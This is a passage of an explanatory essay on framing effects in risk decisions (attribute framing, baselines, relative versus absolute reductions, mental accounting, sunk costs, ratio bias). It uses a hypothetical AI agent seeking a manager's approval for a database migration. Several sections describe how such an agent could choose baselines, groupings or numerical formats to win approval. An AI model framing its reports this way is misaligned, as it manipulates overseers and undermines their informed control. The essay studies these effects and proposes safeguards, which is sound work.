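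Ground beef is the standard example because of an experiment in Levin and Gaeth's *How Consumers Are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information* (1988). Consumers rated beef more favorably when it was labeled "75% lean" than when it was labeled "25% fat", but the difference shrank when they tasted the meat. Levin and Gaeth explained this with an averaging model, in which a judgment is a weighted average of separate impressions. Suppose the "lean" label alone earns the beef 8 out of 10 and the "fat" label earns it 4. If the taste deserves a 6 and counts as much as the label, the ratings become 7 and 5, and the gap falls from 4 points to 2. Direct experience reduces the label's influence if it informs people about the quality they are judging.

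Experience seems to matter in the surgery problem too. The review of communication with cancer patients includes an observational study that separated people who relied on the figures from those who relied on their own experience. Survival wording made people who relied on the figures more likely to choose surgery. The researchers did not assign people to either way of deciding, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

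But a description can also change how people experience a treatment. *Can Positive Framing Reduce Nocebo Side Effects?* reviews studies of side effects that people suffer because they expect them. In one, patients with heart or lung disease received an influenza vaccine after reading either that 60% of people would not get a sore arm or that 40% would. Three days later, those who had read the positive version reported fewer side effects and had missed less work. In another, healthy volunteers took a placebo, and fewer of them reported side effects after positive wording. Among those who reported any, however, the wording made no difference to the number or severity. Because people received real injections and tablets, these studies show that attribute framing affects more than imagined choices, but it changed their reports of how they felt, not their consent to treatment.

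### The example plan as a treatment

A manager who reads "98% of the databases will survive the move" will probably think better of the plan than one who reads "2% will be lost". The effect on approval is less certain. In a meta-analysis of studies on food labels, positive wording improved people's attitudes to products, but its average effect on their intentions was close to zero. A manager with a firm rule, such as rejecting any plan that loses customer data, could prefer the first description and still reject the plan under either one.

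The plan also resembles the surgery in that its losses come early. Assuming no further losses after the move, the company loses 20 databases at once if it moves, whereas if it stays it loses none at once but 50 by the end of the year. An agent that reports losses by date would show "20 lost" for moving and "none lost" for staying at the first date. If managers react as Tversky and Kahneman thought their participants did, this comparison would count heavily against the plan, even though it saves 30 databases overall. If the agent reported "980 safe" and "1,000 safe" instead, the early loss would look minor.

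Running totals could mislead an approver as well. Suppose the agent proposes moving the databases in three stages and reports that 2 will be lost by the end of the first, 8 by the end of the second and 20 by the end of the third. A hurried manager may add these up to 30. Reporting the losses in each stage (2, 6 and 12) is just as easy, and adding them gives the correct total of 20.

The medical experiments don't reliably show how many managers would change their answer, because their participants imagined an illness of their own and read equally detailed figures for two treatments. A manager usually decides about other people's data and may read nothing about the consequences of refusal. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) offers a rough comparison. It combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, counting medical decisions for someone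 else as moral judgments and excluding decisions about one's own care. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations in studies where each person read one wording, and 0.22 after a correction for publication bias. Some of the experiments used versions of the disease problem, so these averages do not measure attribute framing alone.

The lung cancer results are more useful as a warning about expertise. The wording influenced physicians choosing between two familiar treatments, so a company can't assume that an experienced database administrator will be unaffected by it. The company could let the administrator try the plan on a few databases first, much as Levin and Gaeth's consumers tasted the beef. But unlike a mouthful of beef, which reveals a good deal about the rest of the package, a small trial reveals little about a 2% loss rate. If each database has a 2% chance of being lost, a trial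 on 20 of them will finish without a loss about two times in three.

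## The baseline against which a plan is measured

A small trial can teach a manager something about losses during the move, but nothing about the databases that stay where they are. Whether a 2% loss is good or bad depends on that comparison, or on whatever other comparison the proposer picks. The state or course of events with which a description compares a plan is called its baseline. In the example plan, the agent can write several true sentences:

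| Comparison | What the agent could write | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| With today | "20 databases will be lost" | 1,000 − 980 |
| With staying put | "30 databases will be saved" | 50 − 20 |
| With staying put, as a relative reduction | "Losses will fall by 60%" | (5 − 2) / 5 |
| With staying put, as an absolute reduction | "Losses will fall by 3 percentage points", or "one database saved for every 33 moved" | 5 − 2, or 1 / 0.03 |

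The plan sounds harmful only when compared with the number of databases today. According to the summary of prospect theory in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), people typically, though not always, take the status quo as their reference point. Here, the status quo could mean either the 1,000 databases that exist today or the present arrangement, under which the company expects to lose 50 within a year. A manager who starts from the 1,000 sees the move as causing 20 losses, while one who starts from the present arrangement sees it as saving 30 databases. Because people weigh losses more heavily than gains, an agent that wants approval has a reason to mention the databases saved, and a colleague who wants the plan refused has a reason to mention those lost.

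The end date is also part of the baseline. If databases that stay are lost at an even rate, about 4 will be lost in the first month, while the move loses 20. Over one month, the move therefore loses about 16 more databases than staying, and it takes nearly five months to break even. The proposer also decides which alternatives to mention. If a slower copying method would lose only 1%, the proposed move would lose 10 more databases than that method, but "30 databases will be saved" would still be true compared with not moving.

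### Relative and absolute reductions

An absolute reduction is the old risk minus the new one. A relative reduction divides that difference by the old risk, so it doesn't show how large the risk was. Cutting losses from 0.05% to 0.02% is also a 60% reduction, but it would save only one database for every 3,333 moved, and this company has 1,000. The proposer can also choose which rate to divide by. The move raises the survival rate from 95% to 98%, so the agent could describe the same change as a 60% reduction in losses or as an increase of about 3% in survival.

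An absolute reduction also leaves out the starting rate, since a fall of 3 percentage points could be from 5% to 2% or from 50% to 47%. The same is true of "one for every 33". Doctors call the 33 the number needed to treat, and calculate it by dividing 1 by the absolute reduction. A reader who has both rates, 5% and 2%, can calculate all the other figures.

In a randomized trial published in 2011, researchers in Geneva compared these formats by sending surveys to doctors and to patients who had recently left the hospital. The 1,431 doctors and 1,121 patients who answered read about an imaginary study in which a new drug saved more lives than an old one but caused more side effects. The table shows the share who rated the new drug as better than the old one.

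| Description of the results | Doctors | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Survival: 96% with the new drug, 94% with the old | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Mortality: 4% with the new drug, 6% with the old | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| Relative reduction: mortality falls by a third | 93.8% | 89.3% |
| All of these | 69.8% | 71.2% |

The survival and mortality figures are equivalent frames, yet ratings differed by about 16 percentage points. The difference runs against the usual attribute-framing effect, because the new drug looked better when results were given as deaths. This is probably because readers saw the figures for both drugs. Going from 6 deaths to 4 is a drop of a third, whereas going from 94 survivors to 96 is a rise of only 2%. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 value formula also predicts this result, giving the new drug an advantage of about 3.3 when outcomes are counted in deaths and 1.0 when they are counted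 in survivors.

Quattrone and Tversky (1988), in *Contrasting Rational and Psychological Analyses of Political Choice*, had already studied similar choices about public policy. One group of students read about the policies' effects on unemployment and another read about their effects on employment, and the two groups answered differently. Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of study notes on the paper, attributes the difference to people's attention to ratios. Unemployment of 10% looks twice as bad as 5%, while employment of 90% looks much the same as 95%. The example plan's advantage over staying likewise looks larger when stated as losses (2% instead of 5%) than as survivors (98% instead of 95%).

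In the Geneva trial, the relative reduction raised ratings more than switching from survival to mortality did. It also left out the original risk, so readers couldn't tell whether the new drug prevented two deaths in 100 or two in 100,000. Other doctors in the trial read that the new drug extended survival by 50%. This follows from the same results if the death rate stays constant, because patients who die at two-thirds the rate live one and a half times as long on average. About 90% of these doctors also preferred the new drug.

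The researchers had expected doctors to be less susceptible to framing than patients, but found no significant difference between them. Using the group that saw all three descriptions as the baseline, they concluded that mortality rates distort judgment least. That conclusion is open to question, since two of the three descriptions counted deaths and may have moved the baseline group's answers closer to those of the group that saw only mortality rates. The result for the relative reduction is easier to interpret. Compared with people who saw only that figure, those who also saw the survival and mortality rates were less likely to prefer the new drug, by 24 percentage points among doctors and 18 among patients. However, participants rated only one imaginary drug, which nobody had to prescribe or take.

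Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* summarizes a 2011 review in which Akl and colleagues combined 35 studies of health professionals and consumers. People found relative risk reductions more persuasive than absolute ones by 0.66 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.81), though they understood the two about equally well. The review also compared absolute reductions with numbers needed to treat, which contain the same information. People understood absolute reductions better and thought the benefit was larger, but found the two formats about equally persuasive. A format can therefore make a benefit look larger without changing a decision. None of the 35 studies measured what people actually did, and none included policy makers.

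*What do we know about communicating risk?* describes a study that asked patients with high blood pressure whether they would refuse treatment. They rarely refused when they read the relative risk reduction, but 23% refused when they read the absolute risk reduction, 32% when they read the number needed to treat, and 56% when they read their own probability of benefiting.

Drug advertisers have used the persuasive format, the relative reduction. *Quality of Pharmaceutical Advertisements in Medical Journals*, a systematic review, includes a Canadian study that found 22 advertisements reporting changes in clinical outcomes. Half gave a relative reduction, and none gave an absolute reduction or a number needed to treat. Only nine contained enough data to calculate the missing figures, so a doctor who relied on the advertisements usually couldn't have done so. These counts don't establish the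 advertisers' motives.

A proposer can avoid the problem by giving both rates. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions*, a report of a trial about statins, cites an earlier review which found that people perceived a treatment's effect more accurately from the percentages with and without treatment than from a relative reduction, in comparisons that also gave the baseline risk. For the example plan, the agent would write "2% lost if we move, 5% lost over the next year if we stay".

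### Other people's results as a baseline

A proposer can also compare a plan with what happened to someone else. Quattrone and Tversky asked students to choose between political candidates and between economic policies, and found that shifting the reference point could reverse their preferences. Wikisum gives the example of a stagnant economy that is still doing better than those of comparable countries. The incumbent would continue the present policies, while the challenger's might bring growth or decline. Voters who see their country as ahead have something to lose and tend to keep the incumbent. If other countries were doing better, the same stagnation would look like a loss, and the challenger's gamble would be more attractive.

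The participants were Stanford and Berkeley undergraduates answering hypothetical questions, so the experiments are weak evidence of how large the effect is in real elections. It is also debatable whether such a reversal is a mistake. Quattrone and Tversky treat it as a violation of invariance, which is right if other countries' results are irrelevant to what the two candidates would achieve. Outside an experiment, those results may well be relevant, because a neighbor's faster growth suggests that better policies exist.

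The example agent could make a similar comparison by writing that companies like this one usually lose 4% of their databases in a move. The plan's 2% would then look like an achievement, although the company would still lose 20 databases. If the usual figure were 0.5%, the plan would look careless, and the manager would have good reason to ask what the other companies did differently.

### When the baseline is a forecast

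"2% lost instead of 5%" and "98% safe instead of 95%" are equivalent frames, so an approver who accepts one and rejects the other shows a framing effect. "Losses will fall by 60%" and "20 databases will be lost" are emphasis frames, since each is true but incomplete. Adding both loss rates, 2% and 5%, would complete either statement, provided the rates are correct.

The 5% is a forecast of what will happen if the company does nothing, and the case for the plan depends on it. The table keeps losses in the move at 2% and changes only the forecast for staying.

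| Databases lost in a year if they stay | Effect of moving | Change in losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 saved | Down 60% |
| 3% | 10 saved | Down 33% |
| 2% | No difference | None |
| 1% | 10 more lost | Doubled |

A manager who rejects the plan because they expect to lose 1% by staying is disagreeing with the agent's forecast, not responding to the agent's wording. Invariance does not apply, because a forecast of 50 losses and a forecast of 10 describe different outcomes. Last year's loss records might settle the disagreement, but rewording the plan can't.

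The wording can hide the disagreement, though. "20 databases will be lost" depends only on the agent's estimate for the move. "30 databases will be saved" and "losses will fall by 60%" also depend on the 5% forecast, but neither phrase includes it, so a manager who reads only one of them may not know to check it.

A bad forecast may go uncorrected, because once all the databases have moved, nobody can count how many the company would have lost by leaving them. The company could estimate this number by leaving 200 randomly chosen databases in place for a year. It would expect to lose 10 of them if the agent's forecast is right and 2 if the manager's is. But if the agent is right, the company would lose about 6 more databases in this test than if it had moved them all.

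### Baselines that rules fix in advance

Governments face the same problem when an agency proposes a regulation and also estimates its benefits. U.S. federal agencies must analyze the costs and benefits of economically significant rules, following guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) called Circular A-4. GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) compared the 2003 version with a proposed revision and found that both encourage agencies to use a "no-action" baseline, a forecast of the world without the regulation. The forecast should account for market changes, changes in other regulations, compliance with existing ones, and outside factors that would affect costs and benefits. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, a revised circular took effect in March 2024, but OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version.

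Requiring a no-action baseline prevents a proposer from choosing whichever comparison makes a plan look best. The example agent would have to report 50 losses without the move and 20 with it, and could not compare one plan with today and the next with a forecast. The rule also stops the proposer from crediting a plan with improvements that would happen anyway. If the company had already ordered new hardware that would cut losses from staying to 1%, the baseline would have to include that hardware, and the move would no longer save any databases.

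A no-action baseline can still be defined in more than one way when an earlier decision already requires part of the plan. Regulators can compare a rule with the world before the law that authorized it, or with the world with that law in force. The proposed revision of Circular A-4 recommended the second comparison in certain circumstances. Suppose the company has already signed a contract to move 400 of its databases. Compared with the situation before the contract, moving all 1,000 saves 30 databases. Compared with carrying out the contract alone, the plan adds 600 moves and saves 18. Both figures are correct, but a manager deciding now needs the second, because refusing the plan would not cancel the contract.

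A rule about which comparison to make does not guarantee a sound forecast. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group at George Mason University, argues in *Baselines* that an agency should support its baseline with its own data or published research. The center scored the baselines in 72 regulatory analyses from 2008 to 2010, and the average was 2.4 out of 5. Four analyses scored zero because the baseline was unclear or missing. Another 15 scored one, which suggests that the agency had asserted a baseline without evidence. These scores are one group's judgments, but the agencies had official guidance on how to construct a baseline.

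The same rule would have a similar weakness if a company applied it to its AI agents and the agent seeking approval also supplied the forecast. The company could ask its database administrators to estimate the losses from keeping the current setup before they see the agent's plan.

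## Grouped gains and costs, and decisions made after a loss

Even when the manager and the agent agree on a baseline, the agent chooses which results to report together. Compared with staying put, the example plan prevents 50 database losses and causes 20. The agent can report both numbers or only the difference, as "30 databases will be saved".

Mental accounting is the habit of sorting outcomes into groups and judging each group by itself. In *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice*, the economist Richard Thaler (1985) describes two couples who caught salmon on a fishing trip. An airline lost the fish and paid them $300, and they spent $225 on dinner, more than they had ever spent at a restaurant. Thaler argues that a yearly raise of $150 for each couple would not have led to that dinner, although it was worth more. The couples had put the $300 in their mental accounts for windfalls and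 food.

### Four rules for grouping

Thaler asked whether two outcomes feel better when people value them separately, as v(x) + v(y), or together, as v(x + y). The answer follows from the shape of prospect theory's value function:

- Separate gains. Because of diminishing sensitivity, two small gains are worth more than one large gain of the same total.
- Combine losses. For the same reason, one large loss hurts less than two small ones.
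- Offset a small loss against a larger gain. By itself the loss would carry the extra weight of loss aversion, but after subtraction it only makes the gain smaller.
- Set a small gain apart from a large loss. The gain counts for more by itself, where the curve is steep, than as a slight reduction of a large loss, where the curve is flat. Thaler called this the silver lining.

Thaler tested these rules by giving 87 Cornell students four pairs of stories. In each pair, one man had two events happen to him and another man had one event with the same financial result. The students judged which man would be happier or more upset. The table also gives the values from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula.

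| Rule | Two events, or one | Value apart | Value together | Students who agreed with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate gains | Win $50 and $25, or win $75 | 48 | 45 | 56 |
| Combine losses | Owe $100 and $50 in tax, or owe $150 | −200 | −185 | 66 |
| Offset a small loss | Win $100 and pay $80 for a damaged rug, or win $20 | −49 | 14 | 61 |
| Set a small gain apart | Pay $200 for car repairs and win $25, or pay $175 | −221 | −212 | 63 |

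The students agreed with all four rules, but the formula supports only three. In the car story, it gives a higher value when the two amounts are combined. *The Silver Lining Effect*, a mathematical analysis with experiments, explains why this can happen. Separating the gain helps only if the gain is below a threshold, which rises with the size of the loss and falls as loss aversion increases. With a loss-aversion multiplier of 2.25, the gain must be less than about one three-hundredth of the loss, or 67 cents for a $200 repair. For a $6,000 loss, a separate $10 gain adds 7.6 to the formula's value, while cutting the loss by $10 adds 7.0. The students' answers to the car story would fit the formula if the multiplier were below about 1.45. They may have been less averse to losses than the people in the 1992 experiment, or may have thought that winning the football pool would cheer a man up.

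Offsetting makes the largest difference to the example plan. If a manager values the 50 prevented losses and the 20 new ones separately, the formula gives 31.3 − 31.4, or about zero. "30 databases will be saved" has a value of 20. The plan therefore looks pointless in the first version and clearly worthwhile in the second, though the two differ only by a simple subtraction. Reporting a three-stage move stage by stage prevents mistakes in addition, but it conflicts with the rule for losses, because separate losses of 2, 6 and 12 have values that total −35, against −31 for a single loss of 20.

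### Where the rules fail

Thaler warned that people often cannot combine outcomes of different kinds, since winning $100 does not cancel a toothache. He also suspected that people may be unable to merge two losses presented separately. In 1990 he and the psychologist Eric Johnson published a test of this, asking people whether two events would be better on the same day or some time apart. People wanted to spread out gains, as the rules predict, but they wanted to spread out losses too. Thaler and Johnson concluded that a first loss makes people more sensitive to the next one. A proposer can combine losses by writing a single total, but readers who see two losses will not necessarily add them up to make them hurt less.

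Similarity may explain part of this failure. Evers, Imas and Kang (2022), in *On the role of similarity in mental accounting and hedonic editing*, propose that people automatically put outcomes in the same mental account when their most noticeable features match. In six studies, people preferred similar losses close together and dissimilar losses far apart, but similar gains far apart and dissimilar gains close together. If this applies to software plans, a manager will readily combine 12 databases lost on Monday with 8 lost on Tuesday, but not with an overtime bill. An agent would also find it harder to offset lost databases with money saved than with other databases saved.

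Most of these studies measured how people expected to feel or when they wanted things to happen. They don't show how many people would approve a plan in one grouping and reject it in another.

### Bundles of proposals

Policy bundling applies the offsetting rule to votes. *Policy bundling to overcome loss aversion* (Milkman, Mazza and colleagues, 2012) used pairs of imaginary bills in which each bill's loss was smaller than the other's gain. One bill would protect 60,000 acres of forest but eliminate 100 jobs. The other would open 50,000 acres of protected forest to logging and create 125 jobs. The bundle simply listed them as Part A and Part B, for a net gain of 10,000 protected acres and 25 jobs.

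In an experiment with 314 people, 87% supported this bundle, while 56% supported the first bill alone and 45% the second. When participants explained their decisions, only 31% of those who read the bundle mentioned losses, compared with 66% and 56% of those who read a single bill. Those who read the bundle were also more likely to mention gains. Two assistants coded the explanations without knowing the hypothesis, but they agreed on only about three-quarters of them.

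Those votes could occur without loss aversion. To a voter who thinks one job is worth 300 acres, the first bill is a net gain of 30,000 acres and the second a net loss of 12,500, so this voter should support the first, reject the second and support the bundle. A voter who thinks a job is worth 700 acres should reject the first bill but support the second and the bundle. A mix of such voters could produce percentages much like those in the experiment.

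Milkman and colleagues ran a better test in an earlier experiment with 168 people. They asked how many hours a legislator should spend working for or against each bill, with hours of opposition counted as negative. The two forest bills averaged 1 and −31 hours, so consistent voters should have given the bundle about −30, but it averaged 24. Across four pairs of bills, the bundle received an average of 57 hours more than its two parts combined. Answers varied widely, with a standard deviation above 300 hours for one bill, but the difference was statistically significant. Bundling therefore seems to do more than let voters trade one bill for another. It also worked in a third experiment, with 87 people, where the offsetting costs came from different sources, such as deaths from poor restaurant hygiene and deaths from flu.

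Other kinds of bundle can backfire. UC Santa Barbara's *climate change policies lose popularity when combined pausing regulations or social justice* reports a study in which pairing climate policies with other policies sometimes reduced public support. Such bundles are meant to please different groups of voters, but they do not necessarily offset any costs and can give people another reason to object.

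A bundled plan can show an overall gain and still include a step that the manager should refuse. Suppose an agent proposes to retire an old archive, which would save $12,000 but lose 10 databases, and to add a checking step, which would cost $10,000 but save 12 databases. Together the steps save $2,000 and 2 databases, so the plan seems to have no downside. But if each database is worth $2,000 to the company, the checking step gains a net $14,000 and retiring the archive loses a net $8,000. The manager should approve the checking step and refuse to retire the archive, but would have trouble seeing this from the totals alone.

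### A choice after the databases are gone

Earlier outcomes can also change a decision, depending on whether people count them together with the new choice. Suppose the move has gone ahead and the company has lost 20 databases. The agent can restore 5 of them for certain, or try a repair with a 25% chance of restoring all 20 and a 75% chance of restoring none. Both options restore 5 databases on average. The table leaves out loss aversion and probability weighting.

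| Starting point | Restore 5 for certain | Try to restore all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | 15 still lost: −10.8 | 75% chance that 20 are still lost: −10.5 |
| Now | 5 gained: 4.1 | 25% chance of gaining 20: 3.5 |

A manager who compares the outcomes with what they had before the loss chooses the repair, while one who compares them with what they have now takes the 5 databases. The disease problem has the same structure, except that here the manager's history can create the loss frame even if the wording doesn't.

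As in the disease problem, loss aversion does not affect the choice between two losses. Probability weighting matters more, raising the repair's value from −10.5 to −8.7 for the manager who measures outcomes from before the loss. For the manager who measures outcomes from now, it raises the repair's value to 4.06, just below the sure option's 4.12, so that manager is nearly indifferent.

Counting from before the loss can therefore lead a manager to make a serious mistake when the odds are worse. By the same formula, the manager would find a 10% chance of restoring all 20 databases about as attractive as restoring 5 for certain, even though the riskier repair would restore only 2 on average.

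In Thaler and Johnson's 1990 paper, business students who had just lost $30 could take $10 for certain or a one-in-three chance of winning $30, and 60% took the gamble. This is the break-even effect, a preference for options that could erase an earlier loss. Only 40% gambled when the choice after a $30 loss was between stopping and an even chance of winning or losing $9, because winning would not have recovered the loss. Diminishing sensitivity alone would predict gambling in both cases if the students measured outcomes from before the loss. The hope of winning back the full $30 seems to explain the difference.

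After winning $30, 70% of students accepted the $9 gamble. Thaler and Johnson named this the house-money effect, after gamblers who feel they are betting with the casino's money. They suggested that people subtract a later loss from the earlier win, so it doesn't feel like a loss.

Peng, Miao and Xiao (2013), in *Why are gainers more risk seeking*, dispute that explanation. They gave 380 male students at a Chinese military medical university one choice in four versions. In each, the student could end up with 100 yuan for certain or take an even chance of 200 yuan or nothing. When students imagined having just won the 100 yuan, 52% gambled, compared with 34% when it was their allowance and 32% when the two options were described plainly. The fourth version presented the choice the way Thaler and Johnson thought people edit it, and only 27% gambled.

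In a follow-up with medical postgraduates, 88% of those asked about losing the gamble said it would make them unhappy, and most saw it as losing the 100 yuan they had won rather than as a gain shrinking to zero. The researchers concluded that people feel such a loss, but less strongly because the money was a windfall. All of these choices were hypothetical.

Real gamblers show some of the same tendencies. *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?* used records of individual bets on horse races and found that people took more risk after winning, mostly with the money they had won, and less after losing. Those who had lost still preferred to break even, but this did not necessarily lead them to riskier bets.

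Whether people take more risk after a gain or after a loss can depend on how the risk is presented. Weber and Zuchel (2005), in *How Do Prior Outcomes Affect Risk Attitude?*, found that people took more risk after gains when the task looked like a two-stage betting game, and more after losses when it looked like managing a portfolio. A rescue plan for an unfinished migration is probably more like the portfolio, since the manager is deciding what to do with something the company already has.

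### Paper losses and realized losses

The economist Alex Imas proposed another reason for the conflicting results in *The Realization Effect* (2016). A loss is realized when money moves from one account to another, and until then it is a paper loss. Imas found that people take less risk after a realized loss and more after a paper loss of the same size. Participants in the first experiment made four investment decisions. After the third, some of those who had lost money handed the cash to the experimenter, while others only heard their balance. Those who paid invested less in the last round, and the others invested more. Imas argues that payment closes the mental account, so people stop trying to win back the old loss.

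Later tests support a narrower version of this claim. In *Closing a mental account*, Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020) repeated the experiment with 203 people, who could bet up to €2 on each throw of a die and received seven times their stake if their number came up. After losses, people with paper losses bet 16 cents more than those who had paid, compared with 38 cents more in the original experiment. This 16-cent difference was not statistically significant. Most of it came from people betting less after they paid, and paper losses did not clearly make them bet more. After gains, people bet 22 cents more if they had not yet received their winnings. That difference was significant, as was the effect in the whole sample.

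The effect also seems to depend on the kind of gamble. The die offers a small chance of a large win and a large chance of a small loss (positive skew). When Merkle and colleagues tried gambles with even odds, or with frequent small wins and rare large losses, they found no significant realization effect among 304 people. Nielsen (2019), in *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, likewise found little difference between paper and realized outcomes in gambles with rare large losses.

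A manager might chase a loss by approving the plan with a 25% chance of restoring every database, because that gamble has positive skew. A routine step with a 2% chance of disaster has negative skew, and these experiments give little reason to expect loss chasing there.

Evidence from gambling is mixed but mostly favorable. *The effect of paper outcomes versus realized outcomes on subsequent risk-taking* (Flepp, Meier and Franck, 2021) studied slot-machine records from a casino and found that people took more risk after both gains and losses during a visit. After a losing visit, they took less risk the next time they came. But the times at which people left were not randomly assigned, and gamblers may simply have calmed down between visits.

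In *A Clean Slate*, Zhang, Imas and Clark (2024) report an online experiment in which 689 people who had gambled in the past year started with $10 and placed nine bets on simulated gambling websites. After six bets, all had lost money overall. Half, chosen at random, then withdrew their remaining balance and deposited it on a second website, while the others saw their balance and carried on. The withdrawal led people without gambling problems to bet less, but it did not significantly reduce loss chasing among people with gambling problems or at risk of them. Zhang and colleagues also describe an experiment with lottery tickets in which people chased their losses whether or not they had realized them.

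The company's loss stays on paper while everyone still hopes to recover the databases. The company could realize the loss by recording all 20 as gone and having the manager treat any rescue as a new project that starts from 980. This might make a long shot less appealing, though nobody seems to have tested it with software plans. The company should still keep the damaged files, because a rescue with good odds may be worth trying.

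### Money and effort already spent

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that nobody can get back. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in. In a problem published by Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer in 1985, an airline executive must decide whether to spend $1 million on a plane that radar cannot detect, although a competitor already has a better one. 85% of participants approved the spending when the company had already spent $9 million and the project was 90% complete, compared with 17% when the project had not started.

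That 68-point gap overstates the effect of sunk costs, because the first project was also nearly finished. In 1993, Donald Conlon and Howard Garland varied spending and progress separately and found that progress had more influence. Favoring a nearly finished project can be sensible, since it usually needs less additional money. A 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues nevertheless found that both sunk costs and personal responsibility for the original decision increase escalation.

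The Many Labs project also ran a simple sunk-cost test. People imagined having a ticket to see their favorite football team on a freezing day, and were more willing to go if they had paid for it than if it had been free. The effect was about 0.3 standard deviations, half the size of the effect in the disease problem.

An agent can make sunk costs prominent whenever it asks to continue. Suppose it has moved 600 of the 1,000 databases and lost 6% of them instead of the expected 2%. At that rate, moving the other 400 will lose 24 more, while leaving them in place will lose about 20 over the next year. "The migration is 60% complete" is true but does not affect that comparison. If stopping halfway had its own cost, such as paying to run two systems, progress would matter, and the agent should state that cost.

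## Counts, percentages and denominators

An agent that has moved 600 of 1,000 databases can report its progress as a count or a percentage, and it can report a risk either way too. The example plan's 2% loss rate is also 2 in 100, 20 in 1,000 or 1 in 50. These frames are arithmetically equivalent, but some sound riskier than others.

Ratio bias is a preference for a ratio of large numbers over an equal or better ratio of small ones, such as choosing 9 winning beans in 100 over 1 in 10. A common explanation is denominator neglect, focusing on the count (the numerator) and giving too little weight to the total (the denominator).

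### Bean counts and death counts

In Denes-Raj and Epstein's *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing* (1994), people could win $1 by drawing a red jelly bean from one of two bowls. The small bowl held 1 red bean in 10. When the large bowl held 9 red beans in 100, 61% chose it, and 40% chose it when it held only 7. Participants said they knew the odds were against them but felt they had a better chance with more red beans. The effect was weaker when a red bean meant losing $1. The mistake of choosing 9 in 100 over 1 in 10 also cost them only a penny on average.

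*When a 12.86% mortality is more dangerous than 24.14%* (Yamagishi, 1997) found a similar tendency in judgments of harm. Participants rated the riskiness of 11 well-known causes of death after reading death tolls per 100 or per 10,000 people. They rated cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when they read 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice the first. This may be partly because 24.14 people are hard to picture.

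A percentage can also win a plan more support than a count. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) describes an unpublished experiment about an airport-safety measure. Average support was 10.4 out of 20 among people who read that it would save 150 lives, and 13.6 among those who read that it would save 98% of 150 lives. Slovic and colleagues explain that 150 lives is hard to evaluate alone, while 98% is obviously close to the maximum. For the same reason, an agent may win more support by writing "98% of the databases will survive" than "980 databases will survive".

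### Twenty patients in a hundred

The choice between a count and a percentage also affected professionals making a familiar kind of approval decision. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence risk assessment and risk communication*, asked experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to judge whether psychiatric patients would become violent within six months of leaving the hospital. In one comparison, the clinicians read another expert's estimate of the risk and decided whether to discharge a patient. Forty-one percent refused when they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, compared with 21% when they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so.

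Different clinicians read each version, so at least 20% of them would have decided differently under the other wording. Neither answer is a mistake, because discharging the patient exposes other people to a risk and refusing confines a man who would probably harm nobody. The clinicians judged written cases, and no patient's release depended on their answers.

"2 out of 10" also led to much higher perceived risk than "20%", so the size of the count cannot be the whole explanation. According to Slovic and colleagues, people in follow-up studies who saw a percentage imagined one person who was unlikely to hurt anyone, while those who saw a frequency had frightening images of violent patients.

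### The "1 in X" format

People tend to find "1 in 12" likelier and more worrying than "10 in 120". Ratio bias predicts the opposite, because 10 is more than 1. Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014), in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*, repeated the test five times and found no significant difference in three. They then combined all 11 available comparisons, with 1,131 people, and found an average effect of 0.42 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.54), which is smaller than the first studies suggested.

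*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* compared how much risk people perceived in each of four formats. The middle column shows the example plan's loss rate in each format.

| Format | Example plan | Perceived risk, compared with a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 2% | – |
| x in 100 | 2 in 100 | 11 points higher |
| x in 1,000 | 20 in 1,000 | 13 points higher |
| 1 in x | 1 in 50 | 30 points higher |

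The gap between formats may shrink for risks of 0.1% or less. The "1 in X" effect also occurs outside medicine. In *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates*, 76.5% of participants who read an increase as "1 in X" called it high or very high, compared with 54.1% of those who read it as a percentage.

Findings on percentages versus "x in 100" are less consistent. *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* found that frequencies made side effects seem more likely than percentages did in three of four imagined cases. But in *From numerical to empathy*, a study of communication between doctors and patients, people gave higher estimates of small probabilities when they read percentages rather than "x in 100". The "1 in X" format raised estimates of small probabilities and lowered estimates of large ones.

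"1 in X" has another drawback when a plan compares two risks, because the smaller risk has the larger number. In the example plan, moving would lose 1 database in 50 and staying would lose 1 in 20, but a hurried manager could see the 50 and think moving is riskier.

### Numerators, images and skill with numbers

Fuzzy-trace theory attributes denominator neglect to the overlap between the two groups counted in a ratio. The 20 lost databases are also among the 1,000, and people who find such nested groups confusing compare the numerators and ignore the denominators. The psychologists Lee Kirkpatrick and Seymour Epstein proposed instead that people have an intuitive system that processes single numbers better than ratios, and small numbers better than large ones.

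The theories make different predictions when the odds are good. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that people will prefer a large bowl with 90 winning tickets in 100 to a small bowl with 9 in 10. Kirkpatrick and Epstein expected no preference, because the large bowl has more winning tickets but the small bowl's numbers are easier to grasp. They found an almost even split in 1992, but most participants in a later Italian experiment chose the large bowl when they had to pick one. Neither theory easily explains why "1 in 12" seems worse than "10 in 120". A better explanation may be that people imagine individuals and find it easier to picture themselves as the one than as one of ten.

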